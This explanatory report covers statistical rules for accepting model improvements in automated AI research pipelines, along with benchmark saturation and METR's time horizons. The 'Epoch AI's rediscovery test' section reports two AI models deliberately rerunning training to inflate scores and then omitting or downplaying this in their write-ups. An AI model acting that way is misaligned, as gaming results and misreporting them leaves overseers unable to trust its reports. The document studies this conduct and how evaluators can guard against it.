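Some AI agents already allow for noise without being told to. The company Prime Intellect asked agents to improve a training recipe and gave them an estimate of the noise that was slightly too large. The agents measured the noise themselves in 62 of about 100 runs, and those runs were concentrated among the best results. In 42 runs they also discovered that repeating a recipe with the same seed changes the loss slightly, because graphics chips are not perfectly deterministic. This variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds,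 so agents could detect smaller differences between two recipes by comparing them on the same seed, just as giving two models the same tasks makes differences between them easier to detect.

### The AutoScientists rule

*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that account for seed noise when deciding whether to promote a new model. All the agents work from one shared incumbent, so a false promotion distorts every later comparison, a problem known in the paper as "champion pollution".

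The promotion rule depends on the noise floor σ, the standard deviation of the score when the same code runs with different seeds. If a candidate beats the incumbent by more than 2σ, the system promotes it immediately. If it wins by less, the system trains it again with a second seed and promotes it only if both runs beat the incumbent. The system discards any candidate that does not beat the incumbent on its first run.

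The system also estimates σ from the reruns. Each rerun gives a pair of scores for identical code, and after *n* pairs the system calculates σ = √(Σ(difference within pair)²/(2*n*)). It uses a cautious default until it has three pairs, and fixes the estimate after five so that later data cannot change past verdicts. An estimate from five pairs is typically off by about 30%.

The rule is much better at stopping harmful changes than useless ones. Suppose the pipeline knows the incumbent's average score exactly. A change with no effect has a 2.3% chance of beating that score by more than 2σ and a 47.7% chance of beating it by less. In the second case, a rerun confirms the win half the time. The rule therefore promotes the change 26% of the time, compared with 50% for a rule that accepts any higher score. If a change makes the model worse by σ, the rule promotes it 2.6% of the time, compared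 with 16% for the simpler rule. In practice the incumbent's score is noisy too, so the 2σ band is less strict than these figures suggest.

In one study, agents tried to lower the validation loss of a small language model that they could train in five minutes. Gao and colleagues put σ, the variation in loss from changing the random seed, at about 0.0007 bits per byte. Over 93 experiments, the system accepted seven changes and lowered the loss from 0.9777 to 0.9730. The average accepted change therefore lowered the loss by about 0.0007, no more than the seed noise, and one of the seven only recalibrated the starting score. Requiring a 2σ improvement would have missed most of this progress, while accepting every lower loss would have let in many changes that scored better by chance.

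### The optimizer's curse

When a pipeline keeps the highest-scoring of several candidates, the winning score is too high on average because of regressional Goodhart, even if each score is unbiased. J. E. Smith and R. L. Winkler named this effect in their decision analysis paper *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Suppose two candidates are equally good, and each score is independently as likely to be 1 point too high as 1 point too low. The higher score is too low only if both scores are, which happens a quarter of the time. The other three quarters of the time it is too high, so on average it overstates the winner's quality by half a point.

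For the general case, let candidate *k* have true value μ*ₖ* and a score equal to μ*ₖ* plus an error that averages zero. The top score is always at least as high as the score of the truly best candidate, so its expected value is at least the best true value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives this step from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions. The selected candidate, meanwhile, cannot be truly better than the best one. Therefore

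E[top score] ≥ max μ*ₖ* ≥ E[true value of the winner].

The expected overstatement in the winner's score is easiest to calculate when all *K* candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation *e*. It is then *e* × κ*ₖ*, where κ*ₖ* is the average of the largest of *K* draws from a standard bell curve. If *e* is one point, Hu and Tang's values for κ*ₖ* imply that the winner's score is too high by an average of 1.03 points with four candidates and 1.77 points with 16.

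Suppose the candidate that scored 820 in the running example was the best of 16, none of which was actually better than the incumbent. If their measured gains had independent one-point errors, luck alone would give the top scorer an average lead of 1.77 points over the incumbent, close to the 2 points observed. The chance that at least one of the 16 would do as well on the sign test is 37%, compared with 2.8% for a single candidate.

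The expected overstatement is largest when the candidates are equally good. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that real differences between candidates can only reduce it, because a clearly better one doesn't need luck to win. If true values vary by as much as the errors do, it falls by about 30%, to 0.73 points for four candidates and 1.25 for 16.

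Similar candidates also tend to have similar errors in their scores, because they face the same tasks and the same incumbent. An error that raises every candidate's score equally doesn't help any one of them win. In Hu and Tang's experiments, between 44% and 60% of the error variance was specific to each candidate. With that share, the overstatement for four equally good candidates with one-point errors would be about 0.7 to 0.8 points.

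Hu and Tang tested the theory on decisions in which a pipeline picked the best of four rewritten instructions using a test set it had not used before. They measured the true gains on 600 separate questions. With 16 test questions, promoted rewrites looked an average of 9.1 points better than they were, and the theory predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, the average overestimate was 3.2 points, compared with a predicted 3.8, and with 256 it was 0.1, compared with a predicted 1.3. These averages cover only 72 promotions, and the predictions for individual tasks and models were sometimes off by several points.

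Despite the winner's curse, the top score is still the best guide when the pipeline has to pick one of several equally well-measured candidates and has no other information about them. But that score is inflated, so comparing it with an incumbent's score or a fixed standard favors the new model. Scoring the winner again on fresh tasks removes this bias, because the new scores played no part in choosing it.

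Some developers deliberately accept noisy choices during a search. *RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) describes a system that compares three agents on only 20 fresh tasks per round. An agent that is a single point better wins only about 45% of rounds, compared with 33% for a random pick. The system combines results over many rounds and uses the evaluations it saves to create more agents. With the same total of 1,500 evaluations, it beat two more careful search methods on three of four benchmarks. Noisy selection is reasonable while losing agents stay in the pool and can win later, but they don't get that second chance when a promoted model replaces the incumbent.

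### Epoch AI's rediscovery test

A proposer can deliberately exploit the optimizer's curse by training the same recipe repeatedly and reporting the best run. Some of Anthropic's automated researchers did this, as did the models in a test by Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published method that trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it or had internet access.

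When Fable 5 and Sol struggled to make progress, both reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and only for some metrics. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

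After Epoch excluded both models' gains from reruns, Fable 5 had no improvement left. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the published method's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Sol's method also slowed training considerably. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%.

The AutoScientists rule would give limited protection against a proposer that reruns training in private. If a proposer trains a useless recipe 16 times and submits only the best score, that score beats the incumbent's true average by more than 2σ about 31% of the time. Otherwise it almost always falls inside the band, and a run with the second seed confirms it half the time, so the rule promotes the recipe in about 65% of cases. An evaluator can largely prevent this by ignoring the submitted score and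 training the recipe itself with a new seed. If it then requires a 2σ win, the useless recipe passes about 2% of the time, however often the proposer ran it beforehand.

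## Accepting many changes on the same test set

A pipeline that runs for hundreds of rounds rarely has fresh tasks for each one, so it scores every candidate on the same selection set. Most such pipelines use greedy acceptance, promoting any candidate that scores even slightly higher than the incumbent.

Suppose the proposer in the running example no longer finds improvements. Each new candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, but their results differ on 100 of the 1,000 tasks. On fresh tasks, greedy acceptance would promote 46% of these candidates, the chance of getting more than 50 heads in 100 coin tosses. A sign test with a 5% limit on false alarms would promote far fewer, but over 200 rounds it could still make about ten false promotions. The usual remedy for this problem of repeated testing, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed chance of error by the number of tests,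 so the limit for each of 200 tests would be 0.025%.

Reusing the test tasks creates a second problem, which the Bonferroni correction doesn't solve. After the first round, the proposer has learned something about which changes score well on these tasks, and it uses that to design the next candidates. The sign test assumes that nobody used the test tasks to design the candidate, which is no longer true by the second round.

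### How scores reveal a test set

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a proposer that knows nothing about the subject submits 400 sheets of random answers. The best sheet will score about 55% by luck. The proposer can do better by reversing every answer on the sheets that scored below half, so that each sheet agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and then answering each question by majority vote across the sheets. The combined sheet will score about 69% on this test and 50% on any other, because the proposer learned a good deal of this test's key from the 400 scores together, even though it couldn't have worked out an answer from any single score.

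*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions to a public leaderboard. With an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error in the top score grows with the square root of the number of submissions, *k*. Their alternative, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the old score. The worst-case error then grows only as (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3), where *n* is the number of test examples. The proof counts the different histories of feedback an entrant could have seen. The margin limits this number, because a score that must rise by one percentage point each time can improve only about 100 times.

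*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) states the same idea more generally. If everything a proposer has learned from a test set fits into *k* bits, there are at most 2^*k* different things it could have learned. A check that fails with probability β for a candidate fixed in advance then fails with probability at most 2^*k* × β for one designed after the feedback. Ten bits of feedback can therefore multiply the chance of error by 1,024. The paper's Thresholdout algorithm limits feedback by telling the proposer only that the training and test results agree when they are close. If they differ noticeably, the proposer gets the test result with random noise added.

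These are worst-case results, and ordinary reuse usually does less damage. When Blum and Hardt examined the submissions to a real competition, they found little overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) offers compression as a possible explanation. If an AI agent's discoveries fit into a few tokens, they can't contain much information about individual test questions. The random-answer trick works because the proposer is trying to extract the answer key, and most proposers are only trying to build a better model.

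### PACE and the betting test

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces greedy acceptance with a betting game. The evaluator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and gives the incumbent and the candidate the same tasks one at a time. Whenever their results differ, it bets a fraction λ of its current wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. The published version uses λ = 0.5. PACE promotes the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed chance of a false promotion. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20, so eight straight wins from the start are enough. If the tasks run out first, PACE rejects the candidate.

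At most 5% of candidates that are no better than the incumbent can reach the threshold of 20. Each bet on such a candidate is at best fair, so the average wealth can't rise above 1. If more than 5% reached 20, the average would exceed 1. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds whenever the evaluator stops, so the evaluator can check the wealth after every task. But repeatedly checking an ordinary sign test and stopping at the first good result would raise its error rate.

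The guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so PACE could still make up to ten false promotions on average over 200 useless candidates. The bets are guaranteed to be fair only if earlier results on the same tasks did not influence the candidate. ZayxShawn acknowledges both limits and treats the effect of reusing tasks as an empirical question.

In those experiments, a language model proposed changes to the standing instructions of small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion weights) that solved school maths problems. The selection set had only 40 problems. A separate set of 120 tested whether each promotion had really helped.

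In the first setting, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove to raise accuracy by a large amount. Greedy acceptance made three or more promotions per run on average, and 30% to 42% of them were false, while PACE made exactly one, which was correct. With the 1.5-billion-weight model, both rules ended with an accuracy gain of 57 percentage points. With the 3-billion-weight model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the results of greedy acceptance varied so much over the five runs that the difference could be due to chance. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE.

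In the second setting, the models sampled their answers at random and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 promotions per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made less than one promotion per run and stayed at about the starting accuracy. Rejecting every change is the right policy when there is nothing to gain, so this setting can't show how much improvement PACE's strictness gives up. A variant of the first experiment, in which removing the planted instruction added only 18 points, gives some idea. Greedy acceptance gained all 18 points and PACE gained 14.

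The gain in the running example is much smaller, at 2 points. After 60 wins and 40 losses, the wealth is 1.5^60 × 0.5^40, or about 0.03, and the candidate needs 20 to pass. It could still have passed earlier if enough of its wins came first, which would happen about one time in five with the tasks in random order. With this bet, one loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so the wealth shrinks in the long run unless the candidate wins more than 63% of discordant tasks.

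If the candidate wins 60% of discordant tasks, the wealth grows fastest with a smaller bet, λ = 0.2. It would then reach about 7.5 after 100 discordant tasks and 20 after about 150, which would take a test of 1,500 tasks. The sign test, with its probability of 0.028, would have accepted the candidate on the original 1,000. The betting test needs more evidence because it allows stopping at any time.

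Other rules require still more evidence before promoting a candidate that fails tasks the incumbent solved. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts each loss as λ wins and also caps the share of the incumbent's solved tasks that a candidate may fail. If λ is 2, the 40 losses in the running example require 80 wins to offset them, and the candidate has only 60. SAGE had a higher final score than greedy acceptance in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark tested. The researchers note that their test also controls errors only for a single comparison, because the loop reuses its validation set.

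### REUSE and the count of possible histories

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a rule that ensures with probability at least 1 − α that every promotion in a run is a real improvement, even though all rounds share one test set. It does this by restricting feedback to the proposer. After each round, the proposer receives only the identity of the promoted candidate, if any, with no test scores or list of failed tasks. It can still use separate development data without restriction.

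Once the development data and the proposer's random choices are fixed, the proposer's next candidates depend only on the promotion decisions so far. One can therefore work out the incumbent and the next candidates for any possible history of decisions without looking at the test tasks, so an ordinary sign test is valid for each comparison between them. Nobody knows in advance which history will occur, so REUSE divides the allowed error among all of them.

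Suppose each round has *K* candidates and *p* promotions occurred before round *t*. There are C(*t* − 1, *p*) ways to choose which of the *t* − 1 earlier rounds had promotions, and *K*^*p* ways to choose the promoted candidates. That gives C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^*p* possible histories, each of which leads to *K* new comparisons. With eight candidates per round and two promotions before round 10, there are 36 × 64 = 2,304 histories and 18,432 comparisons.

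REUSE gives each comparison an error budget of

δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1)].

The product of the last two factors is the number of comparisons. The first two spread α over rounds and promotion counts. Because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … sums to 1, the total stays within α however long the run lasts. With α = 0.05 and *K* = 8, each comparison gets about 0.0016 in round 1 and about 2 in a billion in round 10 after two promotions.

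REUSE allocates half of each budget to the sign test. In the running example, the candidate's 60 wins and 40 losses would fail even in round 1, where it would need at least 67 wins out of 100 discordant tasks, a lead of 3.4 points. In round 10, after two promotions, it would need at least 80 wins, a lead of 6 points. The test set would have to be about three times as large to detect gains as small in round 10 as in round 1.

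REUSE uses the other half of the budget for a running certificate. For every promotion, it calculates a lower limit on the true improvement and adds it to a total, counting negative limits as zero. The same 1 − α guarantee covers the total, so an auditor can state that the current system beats the original by at least that much on tasks of this kind. The proposer never sees the certificate. Sun and colleagues also describe comparing the current system directly with the original. After several promotions, this can put the lower limit much higher, because it subtracts one margin of error instead of one per promotion.

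Sun and colleagues prove that a broad class of threshold rules needs something like this steep rise in the standard of evidence. In their proof, a proposer attaches a random quirk to each small, real improvement. The quirk has no effect on true performance but may raise the score on this test set. The proposer sets the size of the improvement so that the candidate is promoted only if the quirk raises the score. After many promotions, it combines all the quirks that did so in one candidate that is no better than the incumbent but scores far higher. Promotion decisions alone can therefore leak enough information to defeat a threshold that rises too slowly.

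### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the kind of forest on a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, a language model with 7 billion weights proposed up to eight changes to a small prediction program. They did 30 runs with a selection set of 2,000 examples and 30 with a set of 10,000. They called a promotion false if it brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 examples.

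| Rule | Final gain, 2,000 examples | False promotions in 30 runs | Final gain, 10,000 examples | False promotions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of eight | 7.04 points | 75 | 7.19 points | 71 |
| Sign test at 5% | 6.45 points | 4 | 7.23 points | 3 |
| Sign test with Bonferroni correction | 2.35 points | 0 | 6.90 points | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 0 | 7.19 points | 0 |

Sun and colleagues call the 5% sign test "PACE-style" because it controls the error of each decision separately, but it isn't the betting test that ZayxShawn published. With 2,000 examples, nearly a fifth of the greedy rule's promotions were false. REUSE made about 3 promotions per run, none of them false, compared with the greedy rule's 13. Support for the 95% guarantee comes mainly from the proof, because thirty runs without an error can't confirm it very precisely. A rule that failed in one run out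 of ten would still have no errors in thirty runs about 4% of the time.

The greedy rule nevertheless ended with the same accuracy gain as REUSE. Its false promotions did waste some effort and make its progress reports less reliable.

Besides its acceptance rule, REUSE had the advantage that its proposer could build up a draft on the 20,000 development examples before submitting it for the real test. The proposers in the other arms had the development scores but no draft. Drafting probably explains much of the gap between REUSE and the Bonferroni rule on 2,000 examples. After at most twenty rounds, REUSE requires stronger evidence than the Bonferroni rule, yet it made more than twice as many promotions. A draft can combine several small improvements into one large enough to pass a strict test. A pipeline that adopted the error budget without the drafts might do considerably worse than REUSE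 did in the table.

### Whole runs in the Hu and Tang study

Hu and Tang asked whether better acceptance rules lead to better final systems. Their loops ran for 20 rounds, with four rewritten instructions per round. Rewriting a one-sentence starting instruction often helped, but later rewrites lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the setting.

They then ran a larger study with hypotheses fixed in advance, using four combinations of model and task and eight runs of each rule. The tasks were sorting questions by type (the TREC dataset), sorting customers' banking queries, and school maths. Each loop reused a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 tasks, and they measured the true result on 600 held-out tasks. The proposer saw examples of failures from a separate pool.

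With greedy acceptance and 16 selection tasks, the final system scored 13 to 20 points higher on those tasks than on held-out ones. With 256 selection tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Using more tasks also produced better systems on TREC, where the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but had no clear benefit in maths.

None of the stricter rules tested beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 tasks, the threshold that depends on how good the proposer's candidates usually are, as estimated from pilot runs, ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average. A rule that chose the best candidate on half of the tasks and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Both gaps could be due to chance. On TREC, a 5% sign test did clearly worse than greedy acceptance, by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger.

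The sign test failed because 16 tasks rarely provide enough evidence for it. A candidate needs at least five wins and no losses to pass. Across the 16 TREC runs, the sign test promoted three candidates, while greedy acceptance promoted 41. Only seven of those 41 lowered held-out accuracy, so the sign test avoided a few bad changes but missed many more good ones.

Greedy acceptance may also become stricter when a loop reuses its tasks. Suppose an incumbent scores 820 on the 1,000 tasks, but 15 of those were luck, so its true level is 805. A candidate with a true level of 815 would score 815 on average and lose, unless it shared the incumbent's luck. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. In their earlier exploratory runs, 61% of first-round candidates scored above the incumbent, but only 1.7% did in rounds 11 to 20. By then few candidates were much better than the incumbent anyway, so the researchers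 can't say how many real improvements the lucky score blocked.

One small experiment supports the idea that lock-in can protect a loop. When Hu and Tang drew a fresh selection set every round, the loop promoted twice as many candidates as when it reused the same tasks, but its true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Fresh tasks remove the incumbent's lucky advantage, which also makes it easier for bad candidates to get through. Three runs in one setting are weak evidence against fresh tasks, but they do suggest that a pipeline that adopts fresh tasks should also drop greedy acceptance.

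Like these simple loops, GEPA, a widely used program that evolves instructions for language models, produced inflated scores when run with a newer model. With 16 validation tasks, the measured gain on TREC was 38.8 points, but the true gain was 19.2. On the banking queries, the measured gain was 18.8 points and the true gain was 1.2. A larger validation set made the scores much more accurate but didn't improve the final systems, because scoring each candidate on 256 tasks left budget for far fewer candidates.

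A separate audit can give an unbiased estimate of progress with relatively few evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection tasks uses to score its candidates. The audit removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is about as large as many of the gains, so measuring an improvement of a few points would take several hundred audit tasks.

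### Why the studies reach different conclusions

PACE and REUSE mainly aim to prevent false promotions, and did so in their own experiments, whereas Hu and Tang compared the quality of the final systems. On final quality, the studies' results are closer than they first appear, because greedy acceptance also matched REUSE on Covertype and matched PACE with the 1.5-billion-weight model.

The real improvements available also differed between the two studies. ZayxShawn's loops contained either one enormous gain, which almost any test would detect, or no large gain at all. Hu and Tang's loops on TREC contained several moderate gains, and a rule had to accept several of them on weak evidence to do well. ZayxShawn found that greedy acceptance harmed the weakest model when there was little to gain. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in their exploratory runs on banking queries, but in the planned study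 it shrank to 0.6 points of accuracy, well within chance.

The size of the test set matters even more. REUSE had at least 2,000 examples, enough to establish modest gains under a very strict rule. It would not have worked with 16 tasks, because at eight candidates per round, a promotion in round 10 after two earlier ones would take at least 30 wins without a loss. Hu and Tang didn't test REUSE, and they tried the published version of PACE only on isolated decisions. With 16 tasks, it gained an average of 0.02 points per decision, while greedy acceptance lost 0.47. Their results show that strict tests don't make up for too little data in a loop, but they leave open how REUSE would do with more.

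A developer who only wants the best final system, and can discard a bad one, may reasonably use greedy acceptance with the largest selection set the budget allows, then audit the result on held-out tasks. The stricter rules are worthwhile when every promoted version goes straight into use. Of these rules, only REUSE gives a guarantee for the whole sequence, and it requires a large test set and a proposer that never sees the scores.

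Even that guarantee covers only new tasks from the same source as the test set. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly revise its own harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model. The four earlier methods they compared all raised the score on the tasks used for selection. On unfamiliar benchmarks of office work, these methods kept little of that gain, and several did worse than the original harness.

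The team's own method has a critic that rejects edits tied to particular test tasks, and it limits how many edits a candidate can combine. It also reruns the original harness to measure noise in the scores, then rejects any candidate that falls below the best score so far by more than that noise, so that small declines can't add up unnoticed. In coding, the method gained 6.0 points on the benchmark it used for selection and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified, which it had never used. Both gains are real improvements, but a certificate based on the first benchmark would not have applied to the second.

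## When the tests run out of room

A larger test set helps only if the models still fail some of its tasks. Suppose the incumbent in the running example now solves 980 of the 1,000 tasks. Ten of its 20 failures are due to mistakes in the answer key, so a correct answer on those tasks would not earn the point. A better candidate can therefore gain only about ten more points.

To pass a sign test at the 5% level, the candidate has to solve at least five of those ten tasks and lose none of the 980 that the incumbent solved. With one loss it needs seven wins, and with four losses it can't pass even if it solves all ten. If the candidate really has halved the incumbent's error rate, with an even chance of solving each of the ten and no losses on the 980, it will pass only 62% of the time. When the incumbent scored 800, halving its errors would have meant solving about 100 more tasks, which any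 reasonable test would have detected.

### Saturation as lost information

A test is saturated when the models it measures all score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that the same thing happens at the bottom of the scale, where a bad model and a far worse one both score 0%. A benchmark can rank only the models in between, and models now pass through that range quickly.

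A standard statistical assumption is that an AI model's chance *p* of solving a task rises with its ability along a logistic (S-shaped) curve. One attempt then gives information about that ability in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time, 0.16 at 80%, and 0.02 at 98%. A thousand tasks that the model solves 98% of the time therefore give about as much information as 78 tasks that it solves half the time.

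MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics, went from difficult to nearly saturated in about four years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the best model scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and every frontier model since 2024 has scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would suggest that a model had memorised the answer key, including its mistakes. AI companies have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores.

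### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do, designed a scale that can compare very weak models with very strong ones. Its tasks, mostly in software, range from a few seconds of human work to many hours, and METR pays programmers to find out how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then fits a logistic curve for each model, which predicts the model's chance of success from the human working time. In its simplest form the curve is

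P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon should solve 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. By this measure GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds and GPT-5, released in August 2025, about three hours.

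Locating *h* requires tasks both shorter and longer than it, including many that the model fails. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this made the estimates for recent models noticeably tighter. But Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

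The formula shows why the interval is so wide. With β at 1, a model with a 20-hour horizon should solve 67% of ten-hour tasks, and one with a 60-hour horizon should solve 86%. If all 31 long tasks took ten hours, the two models would differ by about six tasks, not much more than chance variation. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had reached the upper edge of the range by May, at roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

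The human times are uncertain too. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual programmers differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts that people failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

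An error shared by all the tasks has little effect on the doubling time because it multiplies every model's horizon by about the same amount. For the same reason, if a candidate for promotion has twice the incumbent's horizon on the same tasks, badly estimated human times are unlikely to reverse their order. Such errors matter much more to a certificate that permits a model to work unsupervised if its horizon is below, say, 40 hours.

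The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but these are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs to do it. A cheaper option is to have a language model estimate how long people would need. *WeirdML Time Horizons* did this for a different set of machine-learning tasks and found that horizons doubled roughly every five months, compared with METR's figure of about seven. The similar trend is encouraging, but the horizons themselves aren't comparable, because the model estimated times for a typical AI researcher working without AI help.

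Another way to keep models from reaching a test's maximum score is to drop pass-or-fail scoring. In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. A stronger model can always go faster, so this test has no maximum score. But each 1% becomes harder to find as the record falls, so measuring progress still gets more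 expensive.

### The November 2026 update

METR extended its suite again on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially on the extended suite.

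The longest horizons therefore depend on estimated difficulty, without a full set of timed human attempts. This is a reasonable compromise because it makes testing current models possible, but it means the human times are least certain in the part of the scale where new models now fall.

Models did worse on the tasks that call for judgment. In one, they scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. In another, they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers rated as useful.

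This is a problem for a pipeline meant to run without people, because it will saturate its tests and need new ones. A useful test needs tasks near the limit of what models can do, correct answers to those tasks, and some connection to the ability developers care about. A model can sometimes get the answers by working backwards, such as by multiplying two large prime numbers and asking for the factors of the result. Nobody knows how to do the same for a question such as which research direction to pursue next. However, METR's staff were rating evaluations for their own demanding purposes, so models may be more useful for writing routine tests, such as extra checks for a known kind of bug.

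METR's earlier *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found a similar split. Agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take a person weeks, but they were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a program can check success automatically. The tasks that are easiest to train on are therefore also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so benchmark results overstate how capable models are at other work.

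Records of real work support this suspicion. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. That implies a time horizon of a few hours at most, whereas METR had estimated about 12 hours for a model released in February. Success varied widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that automatically scored benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks and badly overstate what models can do at work.

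Naam is probably right about the direction of the error, but the size of the gap is uncertain. OpenAI estimated both the human times and the success rates, while METR timed people on many of its tasks and scored the results directly. An office task may also depend on context that nobody gave the agent. A developer choosing between two models should check whether a lead on a clean benchmark also appears in messier work, even if the messier measurement is less precise.

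### Scoring reliability instead of single attempts

A saturated test can become useful again if the evaluator requires a higher success rate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this argument in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, after Mythos Preview had solved nearly everything in METR's suite. The horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and he pointed out that there was still plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. In the formula above with β at 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon has an 80% horizon of four hours, and the suite has many more tasks of about that length. At 95% the horizon is only about 50 minutes. Failures at that success rate are so rare that a few broken tasks could determine the result.

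The same idea can leave more room to improve on the incumbent in the opening example. Its ten genuine failures may come from a larger weakness, such as 100 tasks that it solves nine times in ten. If the evaluator ran each of those tasks ten times, the incumbent would fail about 65 of them at least once. A candidate without the weakness could then beat it on about 65 tasks instead of ten. Repetition doesn't help with the ten faulty answer keys, which someone still has to find and correct.

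*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) introduces a consistency benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into families of four close variants. Of the 18 models tested, the best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and all five could solve every family if they only had to succeed once in several attempts. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

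Among those five models, the range of scores grew from about 2 points to about 12, and now runs from 80.5% to 92.4%. But scoring whole families leaves 136 results per model instead of 544, which raises the standard error of a score from roughly 0.7 points to 3. The spread between models grew about sixfold while the noise grew about fourfold, so the stricter score separates the models better, but by much less than sixfold.

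Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. This filter removed questions that were already too easy, so the scores don't show how often models fail ordinary simple questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text. A pipeline that promoted candidates on this benchmark would mostly select for better visual perception.

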